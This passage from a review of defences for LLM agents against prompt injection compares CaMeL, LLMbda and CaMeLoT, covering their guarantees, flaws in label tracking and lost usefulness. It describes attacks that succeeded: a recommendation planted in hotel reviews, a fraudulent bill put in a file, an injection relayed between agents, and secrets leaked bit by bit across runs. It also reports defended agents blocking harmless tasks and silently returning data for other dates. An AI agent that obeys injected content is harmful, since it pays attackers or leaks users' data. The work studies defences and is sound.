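Similar limits appear in public tests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which replaces the two-model split with checks in a programming language's type system. In its AgentDojo tests, one injection counted as successful. An attacker planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A as asked but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted any mention of hotel B as a success. The type system worked as intended, because the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user.

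Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report a more serious case in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where they tested their own successor to CaMeL. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent bill. Labels show that the bill came from a file, but they can't distinguish a fraudulent bill from a real one in the same file.

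A planner cannot plan the actions for a request when the user doesn't say what they are. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call such tasks *action-open* and give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Without a defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of these tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of task in which the user names the action.

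Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on such a task, in which the user asked it to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With policies off, an attacker who could edit the file could direct the agent. Control-flow integrity arguably still held, but *T*(*P*) now contained almost any sequence of calls, so the guarantee ruled out very little. The privileged model had written an interpreter for untrusted commands, which is the kind of expressive power that LangSec warns against.

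### Where labels get lost

A guarantee enforced by code holds only if the code is correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a string. The toy assembler lost the boundary between trusted and untrusted content in the same way.

Another flaw is that the interpreter doesn't track labels through lines that a program skips. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never gives the flag the balance's label, even though the flag reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also has an outer loop that lets the planner try again after a failure, and this loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker could recover the rest over many runs.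 The limit of log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits therefore applies to each answer, not to a whole session.

Garby and colleagues' replacement is a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes labels on. They used the proof checker Lean to check their proof that the language has *noninterference*, meaning that changes to untrusted inputs can't affect the probabilities of trusted results, except by preventing the program from finishing. Noninterference is stricter than control-flow integrity, which lets an email choose between branches.

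Strict noninterference would also stop an agent from paying a bill whose amount is in a file. LLMbda therefore has an explicit operation, *endorse*, that marks a chosen value as trusted. The model includes any endorsements in its plan before it reads outside data, and a reviewer can find each one in the code. The two fraudulent payments succeeded because the plan had endorsed the file.

Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. The orchestrator asked the notification agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and included the summary in the request. Each agent followed its own plan, but the notification agent treated the request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read an injection hidden in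 the database and added an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a written instruction and a separate set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is the closest counterpart to a parameterised query so far, because the receiving agent fixes its plan before it uses the values. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how well stronger attacks would work.

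### How much usefulness is lost?

In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence completed 70.2% of the harmless tasks in three of AgentDojo's four suites. In a separate experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues, the same model running with CaMeL completed 21 of the 57 tasks in those suites, or 37%, so the gap is only approximate. Within the AutoDojo tests, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced the completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models.

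CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks across all four suites in Nikolaou and colleagues' run. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. Policies blocked most of the rest, although none of the tasks contained an attack.

Garby and colleagues measured the cost of policies directly on AgentDojo's banking suite. They also tested RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda, which always enforces its labels. These are the shares of harmless tasks completed:

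| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI without endorsements | – | 54.2% |

Each figure comes from 16 tasks run three times and has a margin of error of about 20 points or more. Still, policies cut CaMeL's completion rate by almost half, and RANDORI avoided most of that loss. RANDORI's advantage came partly from endorsements, which also let the two fraudulent payments through.

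The policies didn't stop many attacks in exchange. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack in 97 needed a tool call or file that the plan would normally never include, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop the attack. The other 47 attacks could have succeeded within a normal plan. Even with the policies off, CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs of these combinations. However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the policies were off could target the values the plan passes to its tools.

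*SecureClaw* (2026) instead lets the agent see results before choosing its next step, as agents usually do. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, against 29 for CaMeL in the same comparison. However, it let some attacks through, while CaMeL stopped all 629.

The main reply to complaints about lost usefulness is that better planners lose less. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Commonly, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the calling program continued without detecting the substitution.

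Computer use is harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues report that their version kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

Another response is to accept the loss of generality. Willison quotes Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider the security worth it. That seems reasonable for an assistant with a few known jobs, but people who want a general assistant would lose much of what they want.

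### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. They also warn of user fatigue, in which people asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything. Willison thinks CaMeL is the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". He hopes that good default policies and a clear interface will solve this.

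*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) shows how much of the work is specific to each application. It left CaMeL out of its comparison of defences on a second benchmark because adapting CaMeL's interpreter and policies to that benchmark's general-purpose interface would have meant replacing the core of the defence. It also left out ROPE, another defence that tracks where values come from, because ROPE would have needed new audited rules and tracking code for 349 environments.

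CaMeLoT makes policies easier to apply by checking the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a standard checking program searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. This check covered 22 of the 28 security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues took from CaMeL. The other six depend on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

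CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL couldn't express them.

CaMeLoT can reduce the work of writing rules by asking a model to derive them from the user's request. The model may propose only ten forms of rule, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*", and ordinary code rejects proposals that name unknown tools. This again limits a model to narrow output that code can check. The code can confirm that a rule is well formed, but only the user can tell whether it is right.
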